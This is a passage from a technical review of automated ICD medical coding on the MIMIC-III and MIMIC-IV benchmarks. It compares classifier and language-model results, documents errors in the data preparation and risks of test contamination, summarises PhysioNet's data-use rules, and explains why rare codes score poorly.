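By 2020, most work on text used pretrained language models. Such a model first learns from a large body of text, typically by predicting hidden words, and developers then train it further on their own task. BERT, the best-known early example, did badly at ICD coding. Huang and colleagues found that a standard version had a micro F1 of 40.9% on the full-code test, about the same as the plain convolutional network from 2018.

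BERT faced three obstacles on this benchmark. First, it accepts only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the average MIMIC-III summary has about 2,000. Second, it normally makes its predictions from a single vector representing the text, which worked tolerably for 50 codes (65.4%, against 71.5% for LAAT) but not for the full set. Third, it had been trained on general text, which has little in common with clinical notes.

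PLM-ICD divides the note into segments of 128 tokens, up to a total of 3,072. It processes each segment separately with a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that was pretrained on biomedical and clinical text. It then joins the resulting vectors into one long sequence and applies LAAT's attention to all of it, so the prediction for each code can still use information from any segment.

This reached a micro F1 of 59.8% and a precision at 8 of 77.1%. To find out how much each part contributed, Huang and colleagues removed or replaced one at a time:

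- Without label-wise attention, micro F1 fell to 48.0% and macro F1 from 10.4% to 4.6%.
- With a general-purpose RoBERTa, micro F1 was 54.2%.
- When the model predicted codes for each segment separately and kept the highest probability for each code, micro F1 was 54.6%.

The attention mechanism from 2018 and 2020 still mattered more than the choice of pretraining text. Vocabulary may also have affected the results, since the two best of the four medical models tested had word lists built from biomedical text and so split medical terms into fewer pieces.

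Training details had effects of a similar size. A lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) reduced micro F1 by about 3 points, and keeping the rate constant instead of raising and then lowering it reduced micro F1 by about 4. PLM-ICD led LAAT by only 2.3 points. A new design can therefore appear better or worse than another because of how carefully it was trained.

### Synonyms and the code hierarchy

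Other models use information about the codes themselves. A doctor may write "quit tobacco" when the code's official description is "history of tobacco use", and a model trained on few examples of that code is unlikely to learn the connection.

Mullenbach and colleagues had already tried using the official descriptions. In a variant of CAML, they penalised the model when a code's vector β(c) was far from a vector computed from its description. This was meant to give codes with similar descriptions similar vectors, which should help the model predict rare codes. Micro F1 rose from 61.4% to 63.3% on the top-50 test but fell from 53.9% to 52.9% on the full-code test, which includes the rare codes.

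Official code descriptions may differ too much from the way doctors write, so *Code Synonyms Do Matter* (Yuan, Tan and Huang, 2022) collected synonyms for each code from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database that links medical terms with the same meaning. For 401.9, "unspecified essential hypertension", UMLS also lists "primary hypertension" and "hypertension NOS" (not otherwise specified). The model uses each synonym as a separate query against the note. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* builds on this method and adds terms from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Because the lists were often still repetitive, it selects a small, varied subset for each code.

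Vu and colleagues also built JointLAAT, a version of LAAT that uses the hierarchy of ICD-9 codes. It first predicts three-character categories, such as 322 for meningitis of unspecified cause, and then uses those predictions to choose among the full codes. Macro F1 rose from 9.9% to 10.7%, a statistically significant gain, while micro F1 stayed at 57.5%. The hierarchy made no clear difference on the top-50 test, where only 8 of the 40 categories contain more than one of the 50 codes, so the category usually determines the code.

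Several models from 2020 and 2021 made more elaborate use of code descriptions or relations between codes. HyperCore represents codes in a curved space that suits tree structures, and ISD shares what it learns between frequent and rare codes. RAC (Read, Attend, and Code) focuses on the interaction between the note and the codes. In the results Huang and colleagues compiled, ISD and RAC had higher macro F1 than PLM-ICD but lower micro F1.

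*A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025) combines code descriptions, synonyms and code families. For each training note, the method builds an artificial text from this information about the note's recorded codes, and the model learns from both the notes and these texts.

The highest score in this line of work belongs to Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for abbreviations, common clinical phrases and longer definitions for every code, and added these to the UMLS synonyms. The model also learns which codes tend to occur together. For codes i and j, the strength of the link is

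max( log [ Pr(i, j) / (Pr(i) Pr(j)) ], 0 ).

If two codes each occur in 1% of stays and both occur in 0.1%, they appear together ten times as often as chance would predict, and the strength of their link is the natural log of 10, or 2.3. Codes that appear together no more often than chance have a strength of 0. The model keeps the ten strongest links for each code. It also learns to match the evidence it extracts for a code with that code's own terms, and to separate it from the terms of similar but wrong codes.

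CoLa-ICD had a micro F1 of 58.8% with official descriptions alone, below the published score for PLM-ICD. Adding the synonyms and generated terms raised it by 3.3 points to 62.1%. Its gain over other recent models is only 0.6 points on common codes, those with more than 500 training examples, but larger on rare ones.

### Language models that write out codes

All of these models are classifiers that assign a probability to every code on a fixed list. A generative language model instead writes the codes as text. It can follow instructions and doesn't need a separate output for each code, but it has to produce each code's exact string and can write codes that don't exist.

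The first tests, in 2023 and 2024, used prompting: they gave a general-purpose model the note and instructions without training it for the task. According to *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), those studies found that models often invented codes and were poor at choosing the exact one. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. Its best micro F1 on the full codes of the clean split was 5.7%, with a prompt that included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. About 23% of the codes it wrote were right, but it found only 3% of the recorded ones.

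Results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* tested larger models from 2024 on outpatient notes with ICD-10 codes, a different and probably easier task. Detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8% to 55.6% but lowered that of the smaller Claude 3 Haiku from 41.6% to 27.2%. A weak result from one prompt therefore doesn't show what a model can do, and these models are now old.

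In *LearnActCoder* (September 2026), Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, on MIMIC-III notes as both coder and judge. As the coder, GPT-5 received a prompt that favoured recall. It listed candidate codes with supporting evidence and confidence, then went through the categories again to look for missed codes. As the judge, it checked the candidates against the note and either accepted them or sent them back for revision, for at most three rounds.

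Ghaffari and colleagues also gave the system a memory of errors. GPT-5 first coded 25 notes, and the system turned the mistakes into written lessons. The coder received the lessons about missed codes, and the judge received those about wrongly assigned codes. GPT-5 then coded 150 notes both with and without the memory. The average F1 per note was 42.6% with it and 41.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,000 notes coded with the memory, micro F1 was 43.8%.

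GPT-5's score is well above the prompted Qwen model's and well below PLM-ICD's, but the comparison is only approximate. Ghaffari and colleagues drew their own sample of notes, and the choice of sample affects the score. Without the memory, the average F1 per note was 46.7% on a set of 500 notes. PLM-ICD had also learned the Boston hospital's coding habits from more than 47,000 summaries, while GPT-5 was given lessons from only 25. OpenAI and its competitors have released stronger models since GPT-5, and this result doesn't show how well they would perform.

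Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on notes paired with their recorded codes to teach it the output format and which codes are common. This raised micro F1 on the full codes from 5.7% to 45.8%. The weakness of this stage is that the model learns to imitate the recorded list one token at a time, whereas the test scores the whole set of codes.

They therefore continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several lists for the same note and learns from their scores. The reward r for a list is its F1 against the recorded codes. The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the others in the group:

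A(j) = (r(j) − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If four lists score 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes lists like the fourth more likely and lists like the first less likely. This raised micro F1 to 56.5%. A further training stage gave the model some of the codes it kept missing, as hints that it did not get at test time. Micro F1 barely changed, reaching 56.6%, while macro F1 rose from 19.4% to 20.0%.

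PLM-ICD, which Wang and colleagues retrained on the same notes, still led with 59.7%. On the 50 most frequent codes, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 72.6% before reinforcement learning and 73.6% after it, compared with 68.1% for PLM-ICD. The classifiers may be capable of higher scores on these codes, since CAML scored eight points less than the plain convolutional network. But the change in ranking is plausible, because a classifier scores every code on its list, while a generative model has to produce each code it assigns, which is harder with thousands to choose from.

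The code strings may be part of the difficulty. A string such as 518.81 has little to do with the ordinary language the model learned from, and related diseases can have unrelated codes. *Beyond ICD Codes* replaces the strings with semantic identifiers, short sequences of new tokens that start the same way for similar conditions. The method turns each code's description, synonyms and place in the hierarchy into a vector, sorts the vectors into up to 128 groups, and then divides each group twice more in the same way. A code's identifier is the sequence of groups it falls into.

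In ICD-10, for instance, acute systolic heart failure has the path (40, 109, 0), acute diastolic heart failure has (40, 109, 1), and chronic systolic heart failure has (40, 110, 0). The language model learns to write these paths from notes and to translate between paths and descriptions. At test time, the software permits only valid paths and converts them back into codes.

On MIMIC-III, this raised the micro F1 of Google's Gemma 3 4B from 54.1% to 56.6%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 55.4% to 57.7%. Smaller models gained more, between 3.5 and 3.8 points. An experiment on MIMIC-IV tested whether the identifiers' meaning caused the improvement. Shuffling the identifiers among the codes lowered a small Qwen model's micro F1 from 56.4% to 53.7%, close to the 53.4% it had with ordinary codes, so the new format alone helped little. However, a wrong first token can commit the model to the wrong group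 of diseases.

The baseline in *Beyond ICD Codes*, Qwen3-4B with ordinary codes and no reinforcement learning, scored 55.4%, almost 10 points more than Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the same model. The code sets differ, but *Beyond ICD Codes* kept the rare codes, which should have made its task harder. Its software also ruled out invalid codes and compared several candidate sequences before choosing one. Better fine-tuning and decoding might therefore have produced much of the improvement that Wang and colleagues got from reinforcement learning.

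### The scores side by side

The table gives published MIMIC-III results for the full set of codes, as percentages. The 2018 split is Mullenbach and colleagues' original division of the data. MSATT-KG and EffectiveCAN are convolutional models that, like MultiResCNN, combine information from phrases of different lengths or from several layers.

| Year | Model | Data and split | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Scores from |
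|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Logistic regression | 2018 split | 27.2 | 1.1 | Mullenbach and colleagues |
| 2018 | Plain convolutional network | 2018 split | 41.9 | 4.2 | Mullenbach and colleagues |
| 2018 | CAML | 2018 split | 53.9 | 8.8 | Mullenbach and colleagues |
| 2019 | MSATT-KG | 2018 split | 55.3 | 9.0 | Vu and colleagues |
| 2019 | MultiResCNN | 2018 split | 55.2 | 8.5 | Vu and colleagues |
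| 2020 | HyperCore | 2018 split | 55.1 | 9.0 | Huang and colleagues |
| 2020 | LAAT | 2018 split | 57.5 | 9.9 | Vu and colleagues |
| 2020 | JointLAAT | 2018 split | 57.5 | 10.7 | Vu and colleagues |
| 2021 | ISD | 2018 split | 55.9 | 11.9 | Huang and colleagues |
| 2021 | RAC | 2018 split | 58.6 | 12.7 | Huang and colleagues |
| 2021 | EffectiveCAN | 2018 split | 58.9 | 10.6 | Huang and colleagues |
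| 2022 | PLM-ICD | 2018 split | 59.8 | 10.4 | Huang and colleagues |
| 2026 | CoLa-ICD | All 8,929 codes | 62.1 | 13.5 | Cheng and colleagues |
| 2026 | CAML, retrained | Clean split | 50.9 | 18.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | MultiResCNN, retrained | Clean split | 53.4 | 15.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | LAAT, retrained | Clean split | 54.6 | 20.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | PLM-ICD, retrained | Clean split | 59.7 | 28.3 | Wang and colleagues |
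| 2026 | Qwen3-4B, best prompt | Clean split | 5.7 | 0.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | Clean split | 45.8 | 17.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning and hints | Clean split | 56.6 | 20.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 4B, ordinary codes | 2023 replication's splits, all 8,929 codes | 54.1 | 9.8 | *Beyond ICD Codes* |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 4B, semantic identifiers | 2023 replication's splits, all 8,929 codes | 56.6 | 11.7 | *Beyond ICD Codes* |
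| 2026 | GPT-5 with error memory | 1,000 sampled notes | 43.8 | – | Ghaffari and colleagues |

Only scores from the same split are comparable. PLM-ICD's macro F1, for instance, is 10.4% on the 2018 split and 28.3% on the clean split. Even within the 2018 split, Vu et al. and Huang et al. copied competing models' scores from the original papers, so the models they compare differ in tuning as well as design.

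The rows for retrained models are better evidence, because Wang and colleagues gave every classifier the same notes and chose each one's decision threshold in the same way. From lowest to highest micro F1, the order is still CAML, MultiResCNN, LAAT and PLM-ICD, as in the original papers. MultiResCNN again has a lower macro F1 than CAML despite its higher micro F1. The ranking of these four designs therefore looks fairly reliable.

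Differences of less than a point in micro F1 can come from training rather than model design. PLM-ICD's micro F1 varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, and changes to the training schedule moved it by several points. EffectiveCAN's 0.3-point lead over RAC is therefore no reason to prefer its design.

The recent gains would also change a coder's work only slightly. For stays with 16 recorded codes, going from PLM-ICD's published 59.8% to CoLa-ICD's 62.1% would add roughly one correct code for every three stays, if both models predicted 16 codes each time. The retrained PLM-ICD, with a recall of 58.4% and a precision of 61.0%, would on average find about nine of the 16 codes, miss seven and add six that the coders did not record.

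## Replications: errors in the data preparation and unequal comparisons

Most published scores on the benchmark depend on the data-preparation program that Mullenbach and colleagues released with CAML in 2018. Many later researchers also copied CAML's published scores into their own tables instead of rerunning the model. Teams that did rerun the models found mistakes in the program and poorly tuned baselines. The ranking of the main model designs on the full-code test stays mostly the same after these corrections, but the size of the gains is much less certain.

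### Lost zeros and repeated codes

Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *AnEMIC*, rebuilt the data preparation and found two errors in the original.

The first error removed zeros from codes. MIMIC-III stores codes without the decimal point, so 401.9 appears as 4019. The 2018 program loaded the code tables without specifying that the entries were text, so the software read some codes as numbers and turned 0040 into 40. This affected more than 190 codes. The program then inserted the decimal points, saved the codes to a file and loaded that file in the same way, which removed more zeros. One affected code was 93.90, which stands for a form of breathing support that needs no tube. Kim and colleagues count 2,233 entries for "93.9" under the old program and 2,663 for 93.90 when the codes load as text, so the error seems to have split one code in two.

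Much of this damage doesn't affect a model's score. If 0040 turns into 40 in every stay, a model can learn to predict 40 just as well. Merging two codes or splitting one does affect the score. The damage would matter more in a hospital, because 93.9 is only a category heading and a billing claim needs the full code.

The second error came from repeated codes. MIMIC-III can list a code several times for one stay, presumably because the patient had the same procedure more than once. One stay lists 33.24, an endoscopic biopsy of the airways, 11 times. The 2018 program counted every entry when it picked the 50 most frequent codes, so it counted 33.24 3,188 times, although only 2,607 stays have it.

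As a result, the top-50 test wrongly includes codes 33.24 and 45.13 (an endoscopy of the small intestine) instead of 93.90 and V45.82 (a past coronary angioplasty). The developers of a later model, TransICD, fixed the zeros but not the repeats, which gave them a third list of 50. Two papers can therefore report top-50 scores on slightly different codes. *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* still took its top-50 data from the original 2018 benchmark, more than a year after *AnEMIC* appeared.

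### Rerunning the models on old and corrected data

Kim and colleagues first ran six models three times each on the old data to check their versions against the published results. On the full-code test, the plain convolutional network matched its published micro F1 of 41.9%, and MultiResCNN scored 55.1%, compared with a published 55.2%. CAML scored below its published results, with a micro F1 of 50.2% instead of 53.9% and a macro F1 of 5.7% instead of 8.8%.

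CAML's precision at 8 dropped much less, from 70.9% to 69.8%. That score doesn't use a decision threshold, so the rerun model ranked the most likely codes almost as well as the original. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from how many of the rerun model's probabilities cleared the threshold.

Correcting the codes raised each of the six models' micro F1 by only 0.1 to 0.6 points on the full-code test, but the gains were large on the top-50 test.

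| Model | Micro F1, old top-50 data | Micro F1, corrected top-50 data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| CAML | 59.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiResCNN | 66.6 | 72.0 |
| DCAN (convolutions with gaps, to cover a wider span) | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| TransICD (a small transformer) | 63.7 | 67.9 |
| Fusion (convolutions plus a transformer) | 67.7 | 72.7 |

Extra training notes are a more likely cause of this rise than the two corrected codes, though nobody has tested each change separately. Kim and colleagues also stopped cutting the data down to the size that Shi and colleagues used in 2017, so their version has 44,728 training notes instead of 8,066, and 3,234 test notes instead of 1,729. Scores hardly moved on the full-code test, where the codes changed but the notes did not.

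With more notes, CAML trailed the plain network by 0.3 points instead of 5.9, and the gap between the best and worst of the six models fell from 9.7 points to 4.8. The small training set had apparently exaggerated the differences between designs. The new scores may still be too low, because Kim and colleagues kept the settings that each model's developers had chosen for the old data.

### A baseline that nobody had tuned

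Settings alone can produce a difference of this size. Mullenbach and colleagues suspected that CAML lost to the plain network on the top-50 test because they had reused its settings from the full-code task. *Parameter Selection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) checked this by tuning both models.

They first ran both models with the original settings in two separate programs. After some adjustments, the programs gave identical results, 61.0% for CAML and 62.6% for the plain network, both close to the published scores. They then tried 120 combinations of three settings: the number of filters, the width of the window, and dropout (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They repeated this with three random seeds, which set a model's starting values.

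CAML's micro F1 rose to 68.4% and the plain network's to 65.9%. So, at least on the old data, the settings explain why CAML scored lower than the plain network in the published top-50 results.

The result also undercuts many later claims of progress on the top-50 test, because beating an untuned baseline is poor evidence of improvement. Liu and colleagues list 13 results from 11 papers that had copied the untuned scores as their baseline. Only three of those results beat the tuned CAML, the highest being LAAT's 71.5%. Three others fell below even the tuned plain network. This doesn't prove that CAML is the better design, since the newer models might also improve with more tuning.

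Even the ranking of CAML and the plain network on common codes is unsettled. *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment* reports that a carefully trained plain network outperformed attention-based models on a subset of MIMIC-III with frequent codes. Gan and colleagues point to the same reversal in the 2023 replication by Edin and colleagues, where the plain network ranked above CAML by macro AUC-ROC on the top-50 test but last of six models on the full-code test. Researchers who use top-50 results to choose a design for the full-code test could easily choose the wrong one.

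Such checks need working code. PhysioNet's current data use agreement requires anyone who openly publishes results to contribute the code that produced them, yet Liu and colleagues found no public code for six of the 11 papers. Kim and colleagues chose only models whose code was available. Neither their study nor the 2023 replication reran HyperCore, MSATT-KG, ISD, RAC or EffectiveCAN, so the scores for those five models still come from their developers' own reports.

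### The 2023 replication and its clean split

In the most thorough rerun, *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin and colleagues compared six models: the plain convolutional network, a recurrent network called Bi-GRU, CAML, MultiResCNN, LAAT and PLM-ICD. They concluded that several had underperformed because of weak settings, badly sampled test sets and insufficient evaluation. They therefore used the same experimental setup for all six, including the tuning of settings and decision thresholds, and recalculated macro F1, as described earlier.

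They also built the clean split, which keeps only codes that occur at least ten times in MIMIC-III. It divides the notes by stratified sampling, which spreads each code's cases proportionally across the three sets. A code with 20 cases would ideally have about 15 in the training set, two in the validation set and three in the test set. Under the 2018 division, all 20 could end up in the training set.

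*Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the clean split has 52,712 notes and 3,681 codes, with 72.9% of the notes for training, 10.6% for validation and 16.6% for testing. The test set therefore has about 8,750 notes, more than twice the 3,372 in the 2018 version, so chance affects the scores less.

The split excludes 5,244 codes, well over half of the total. These codes are so rare that excluding them reduces the average number of codes per note only from 15.9 to 15.6. PLM-ICD has a micro F1 of 59.6% on the clean split. If it predicts about as many codes as the coders recorded and would never predict an excluded code, restoring the excluded codes would lower its micro F1 to about 59.0%. Its macro F1 would fall much further, from 26.6% to 11.0%, if each excluded code were given an F1 of zero.

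The rare codes matter more to a hospital than their effect on micro F1 suggests. About a fifth of the notes (10,653) have at least one of them, so a model with a perfect score on the clean split would leave those stays incompletely coded.

Edin and colleagues ran the same six models on MIMIC-IV, which has separate sets of stays coded in ICD-9 and ICD-10. The table shows those scores beside the MIMIC-III results for the 2018 split. Scores in different columns aren't comparable, but how the models rank within each column is informative.

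| Model | Micro F1, published, 2018 split | Micro F1, rerun by Kim and colleagues, 2018 split | Micro F1 / macro F1, MIMIC-IV ICD-9 | Micro F1 / macro F1, MIMIC-IV ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 41.9 | 41.9 | 52.4 / 12.6 | 47.2 / 8.0 |
| Bi-GRU | 41.7 | – | 55.5 / 16.6 | 50.1 / 10.6 |
| CAML | 53.9 | 50.2 | 58.6 / 19.3 | 55.4 / 16.0 |
| MultiResCNN | 55.2 | 55.1 | 60.4 / 27.7 | 56.9 / 21.1 |
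| LAAT | 57.5 | – | 61.7 / 26.4 | 57.9 / 20.3 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.8 | – | 62.6 / 29.8 | 58.5 / 21.1 |

The models from CAML to PLM-ICD rank in the same order by micro F1 in every column, and Wang and colleagues found the same order on the clean split in 2026. The gain from the plain network to CAML is still the largest, but it falls from 12.0 points as published to 8.3 in Kim and colleagues' rerun, and to 6.2 and 8.2 on the two parts of MIMIC-IV. LAAT's lead over MultiResCNN falls from 2.3 points as published to between 1.0 and 1.3 in the reruns.

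PLM-ICD's lead over LAAT varies most. It was 2.3 points as published, 0.9 and 0.6 on MIMIC-IV, and 5.1 in Wang and colleagues' rerun on the clean split. Their PLM-ICD scored 59.7%, almost the same as Edin and colleagues had found on that split, so the model's score there seems reliable. The size of its lead depends on the data and on how well each team trained the other models.

The ranking of models by macro F1 is less stable. MultiResCNN scored lower than CAML in the published results and in Wang and colleagues' rerun, but on MIMIC-IV it scored 8.4 points higher on ICD-9 and 5.1 points higher on ICD-10.

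PLM-ICD also varies between training runs. On MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 notes, Liu and Nguyen list a standard deviation of 0.7 points for its micro F1 and 2.3 for its macro F1, against 0.1 and 0.4 for LAAT. A lead of 0.6 points is therefore within PLM-ICD's ordinary variation. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) describes a worse case, in which PLM-ICD, trained with Edin and colleagues' code on another split, scored notably lower than published. The researchers left the model out of their results rather than search for a better random seed. A hospital that retrained the model on its own notes could run into the same problem.

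### Contact with the test notes

A score can also be misleading if the model was trained on the test notes. Even without the codes, this training gives the model some exposure to the language of the notes, but the problem is more serious if the model has also learned the recorded codes, because those are the answers it is tested on.

Kim and colleagues found that CAML's 2018 program computed its word vectors from all the summaries, including the test notes, while their own program used only the training notes. The vectors contain no information about which codes belong to which note. The benefit was probably small, because the plain network, whose published version used vectors from the same program, still scored 41.9% when rerun without them.

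PLM-ICD's language model was very likely pretrained on the benchmark's test summaries, again without the codes. Its pretraining text included clinical notes, and researchers get most of their public clinical notes from MIMIC, so the test summaries were included unless the developers removed them. When Huang and colleagues used a general-purpose language model instead, micro F1 fell by 5.6 points. That drop is a rough upper limit on the effect of having the test summaries in the pretraining text, since some of it must come from losing medical vocabulary and general familiarity with clinical writing.

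MIMIC-IV offers a partial check because its ICD-10 stays date from 2015 or later. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so pretraining on it could not have included these notes. PLM-ICD's lead over LAAT is smallest on them, which would be expected if pretraining on MIMIC-III had inflated the lead elsewhere. The larger training set would also explain the smaller lead, because pretraining helps less when there is more training data. The ICD-10 dataset has 122,278 notes to split between training and testing, compared with 52,712 in MIMIC-III.

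Huang and colleagues also tested PLM-ICD on MIMIC-II, where it scored 50.4% against LAAT's 48.6%. They took this as evidence that the model generalises to other data. But Kim and colleagues describe MIMIC-II as a subset of MIMIC-III, with records from 2001 to 2008, so the result is weak evidence that the model would do well at other hospitals. The test notes may again have been in the pretraining text.

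DualLAAT, which Liu and Nguyen introduced in 2026, may have been trained on some of the test answers. It represents each code by its written description, so a single model can learn from both ICD-9 and ICD-10 notes. They trained it on the training sets of MIMIC-III and both parts of MIMIC-IV. On the clean split, it scored a micro F1 of 61.8% and a macro F1 of 33.3%, compared with 59.6% and 26.6% for PLM-ICD.

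MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover the years 2008 to 2012 at the same hospital. A stay from 2010, along with its codes, could therefore be in both MIMIC-IV's training set and MIMIC-III's test set. Liu and Nguyen acknowledge this problem but say they could not identify shared patients because the two databases use different patient numbers.

The results are consistent with this suspicion but do not confirm it. DualLAAT's micro F1 was 2.2 points above PLM-ICD's on MIMIC-III and 0.8 points above on MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 notes, but 0.5 points below on the ICD-10 notes, where this kind of overlap is impossible. However, MIMIC-III is the smallest of the three collections, so extra training notes could help most there. Training the model without any MIMIC-IV stays from before 2013 would help separate the two explanations.

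### Testing commercial models under the data-use terms

Outsiders can't check what text a commercial model such as GPT-5 was trained on. Only credentialed users can access MIMIC-III, so a company is less likely to have collected the notes from the open web. Users may still have leaked some by posting files or pasting notes into a chatbot. None of the studies discussed here documents such a leak, and GPT-5's micro F1 of 43.8% in Ghaffari and colleagues' test is well below what a model would get by remembering the recorded codes.

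PhysioNet's licence forbids users to share access to the data with others and permits only scientific research. In April 2023, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* stated that the ban on sharing prohibits researchers from sending notes to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's API. For work with GPT models, it suggested options such as Microsoft's Azure service, with human review of the data turned off.

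PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) is more cautious and endorses no service. It strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure it keeps none of the data, doesn't train on it and allows no human review. The notice warns that even services that promise "zero data retention" may still keep some data through internal logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they can't verify.

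These rules make open models such as Qwen and Gemma, which researchers can run themselves, easier to test than the strongest commercial models, so the benchmark may give an outdated picture of what commercial models can do. The rules also protect the test, because a company that keeps no notes can't train its next model on them. A study of a commercial model should name the service and its retention terms, to show compliance and to let readers judge the risk that later models will have trained on the notes.

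In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), PhysioNet asks researchers to treat any model derived from the notes as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. Someone who wants to rerun a trained model exactly may therefore need credentials for both the model and the notes.

### Comparing two published scores

Take the two highest MIMIC-III results so far, CoLa-ICD's micro F1 of 62.1% and DualLAAT's 61.8%. A reader who wants to know which model is better has to check several things first:

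- **The codes and notes.** CoLa-ICD's score covers 8,929 codes and DualLAAT's covers 3,681. By the calculation above for PLM-ICD, the missing codes could be worth about half a point, which is more than the difference between the two models. The label "top-50" or "full" isn't enough, because several versions of each are in circulation.
- **The training data.** DualLAAT also learned from the MIMIC-IV notes, some of which may duplicate test stays.
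- **Who ran the competing models.** Liu and Nguyen took PLM-ICD's scores from the 2023 replication, which had tuned it with care. Many older papers copied scores from the original publications, where the tuning was uneven.
- **The settings and the threshold.** A new model that its developers tuned at length will usually beat an old one left at its defaults. On the top-50 test, tuning was worth 7 points to CAML.
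- **The number of training runs.** DualLAAT's score is an average over three runs. A single run of a model as variable as PLM-ICD could be off by a point in either direction.

The 0.3-point difference between CoLa-ICD and DualLAAT is therefore no reason to prefer either. To rank them, one team would have to tune both with equal effort and train each several times on the same notes and codes.

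## Results by code frequency

A single overall score doesn't show how much a model's reliability varies from code to code. CoLa-ICD, which has the highest published micro F1 on the full-code test, scores 69.3% on codes with more than 500 training examples and 19.4% on codes with ten or fewer. Well over half of the codes in the data are in the second group.

### A few common codes and thousands of rare ones

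The most frequent code in MIMIC-III, 401.9 (unspecified hypertension), appears 20,053 times (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Rare Codes Count*), or in about 38% of stays. Frequencies drop quickly after that. *TransICD* (Biswas, 2021) reports that only 1.84% of the diagnosis codes, or about 127, appear in more than 1,000 summaries, while 87.5% of all codes appear in fewer than 100. According to *Rare Codes Count*, these less frequent codes make up 12% of the data, which presumably means 12% of all code assignments.

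Cheng and colleagues grouped the codes into five bands by how often they occur in the training set. Only 283 codes have more than 500 examples, and 5,336 have between one and ten. The bands add up to 8,692 codes, so the other 237 of the 8,929 apparently have no training examples.

Rare codes are a routine part of a coder's work because each stay has so many codes. The top 50 codes make up only 34% of code assignments and never cover a whole stay. Even the top 800 fully cover only 20.48% of stays, according to Gan and colleagues. If each of a stay's 16 codes had an independent 90.5% chance of being in the top 800, all 16 would be in it only about 20% of the time (0.905¹⁶ ≈ 0.20). A model limited to those codes could therefore handle about nine in ten code assignments and still leave four in five stays incomplete. When only the first-listed diagnosis was counted, which usually matters most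 for payment, the top 50 covered only 8% more.

The imbalance in code frequency is worse with ICD-10. The hospital stays coded in ICD-10 in MIMIC-IV use 26,096 distinct codes, and over 70% of them occur fewer than ten times, according to *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025).

### Why rare codes fail

The most obvious problem is the lack of positive examples. A model with label-wise attention has to learn which phrases matter for each code, and a handful of notes may share many phrases unrelated to the code. Code 484.7, pneumonia in certain fungal infections, has 17 documents in MIMIC-III. Chen and colleagues found that the words a standard label-wise attention model relied on for this code included "discharge", "date" and "marrow". The first two appear in almost every summary.

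The training objective also does little to improve predictions for such codes. Suppose a code has five positive examples among the 47,724 training notes. A model that ignores the text and gives the code a probability of 5/47,724, or about 0.0001, for every note has a total cross-entropy loss of about 51 for that code. Learning to recognise the code perfectly would therefore reduce the loss by at most 51. For hypertension, which applies to 37% of training notes, the equivalent figure is about 31,000. Because training reduces the total loss, the common codes largely determine the parts of the model that all codes share.

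Rare codes also seldom appear during training. Cheng and colleagues trained CoLa-ICD on batches of six notes, so a code with five examples would appear in at most five of the roughly 8,000 batches in each pass through the training data. In *Code Like Humans* (2025), Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues argue that this kind of training leads models to predict rare codes too seldom.

The decision threshold can then hide whatever the model did learn. Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept the one with the best micro F1, which depends mostly on common codes. If a model gives a rare code a probability of 0.08 in the one note that has it and 0.0001 in all the others, it has ranked the notes perfectly. But 0.08 is below every threshold they tried, so the model never predicts the code and the code's F1 is 0.

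Chen and colleagues' tests on codes with two to ten training examples suggest that this happens in practice. MultiResCNN ranked these codes slightly better than TransICD, with a micro AUC-ROC of 81.7% against 79.9%, but its micro F1 was 0.65%, against 5.54% for TransICD. TransICD is trained with a wider margin for rare codes, which may push more of their probabilities above the threshold.

Finally, the benchmark can't measure performance on an individual rare code. A code with ten cases in the whole database would have about two in the test set of the clean split. These are some of the possible results for such a code:

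| Test notes found | False alarms | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When a code appears in only two test notes, a model with no false positives for that code gets an F1 of 0 if it finds neither note, 0.67 if it finds one and 1 if it finds both. If it finds one, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. Even if it finds both, its true recall could be as low as 16%. A hospital therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether a model will recognise a particular rare disease.

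### Scores by frequency band

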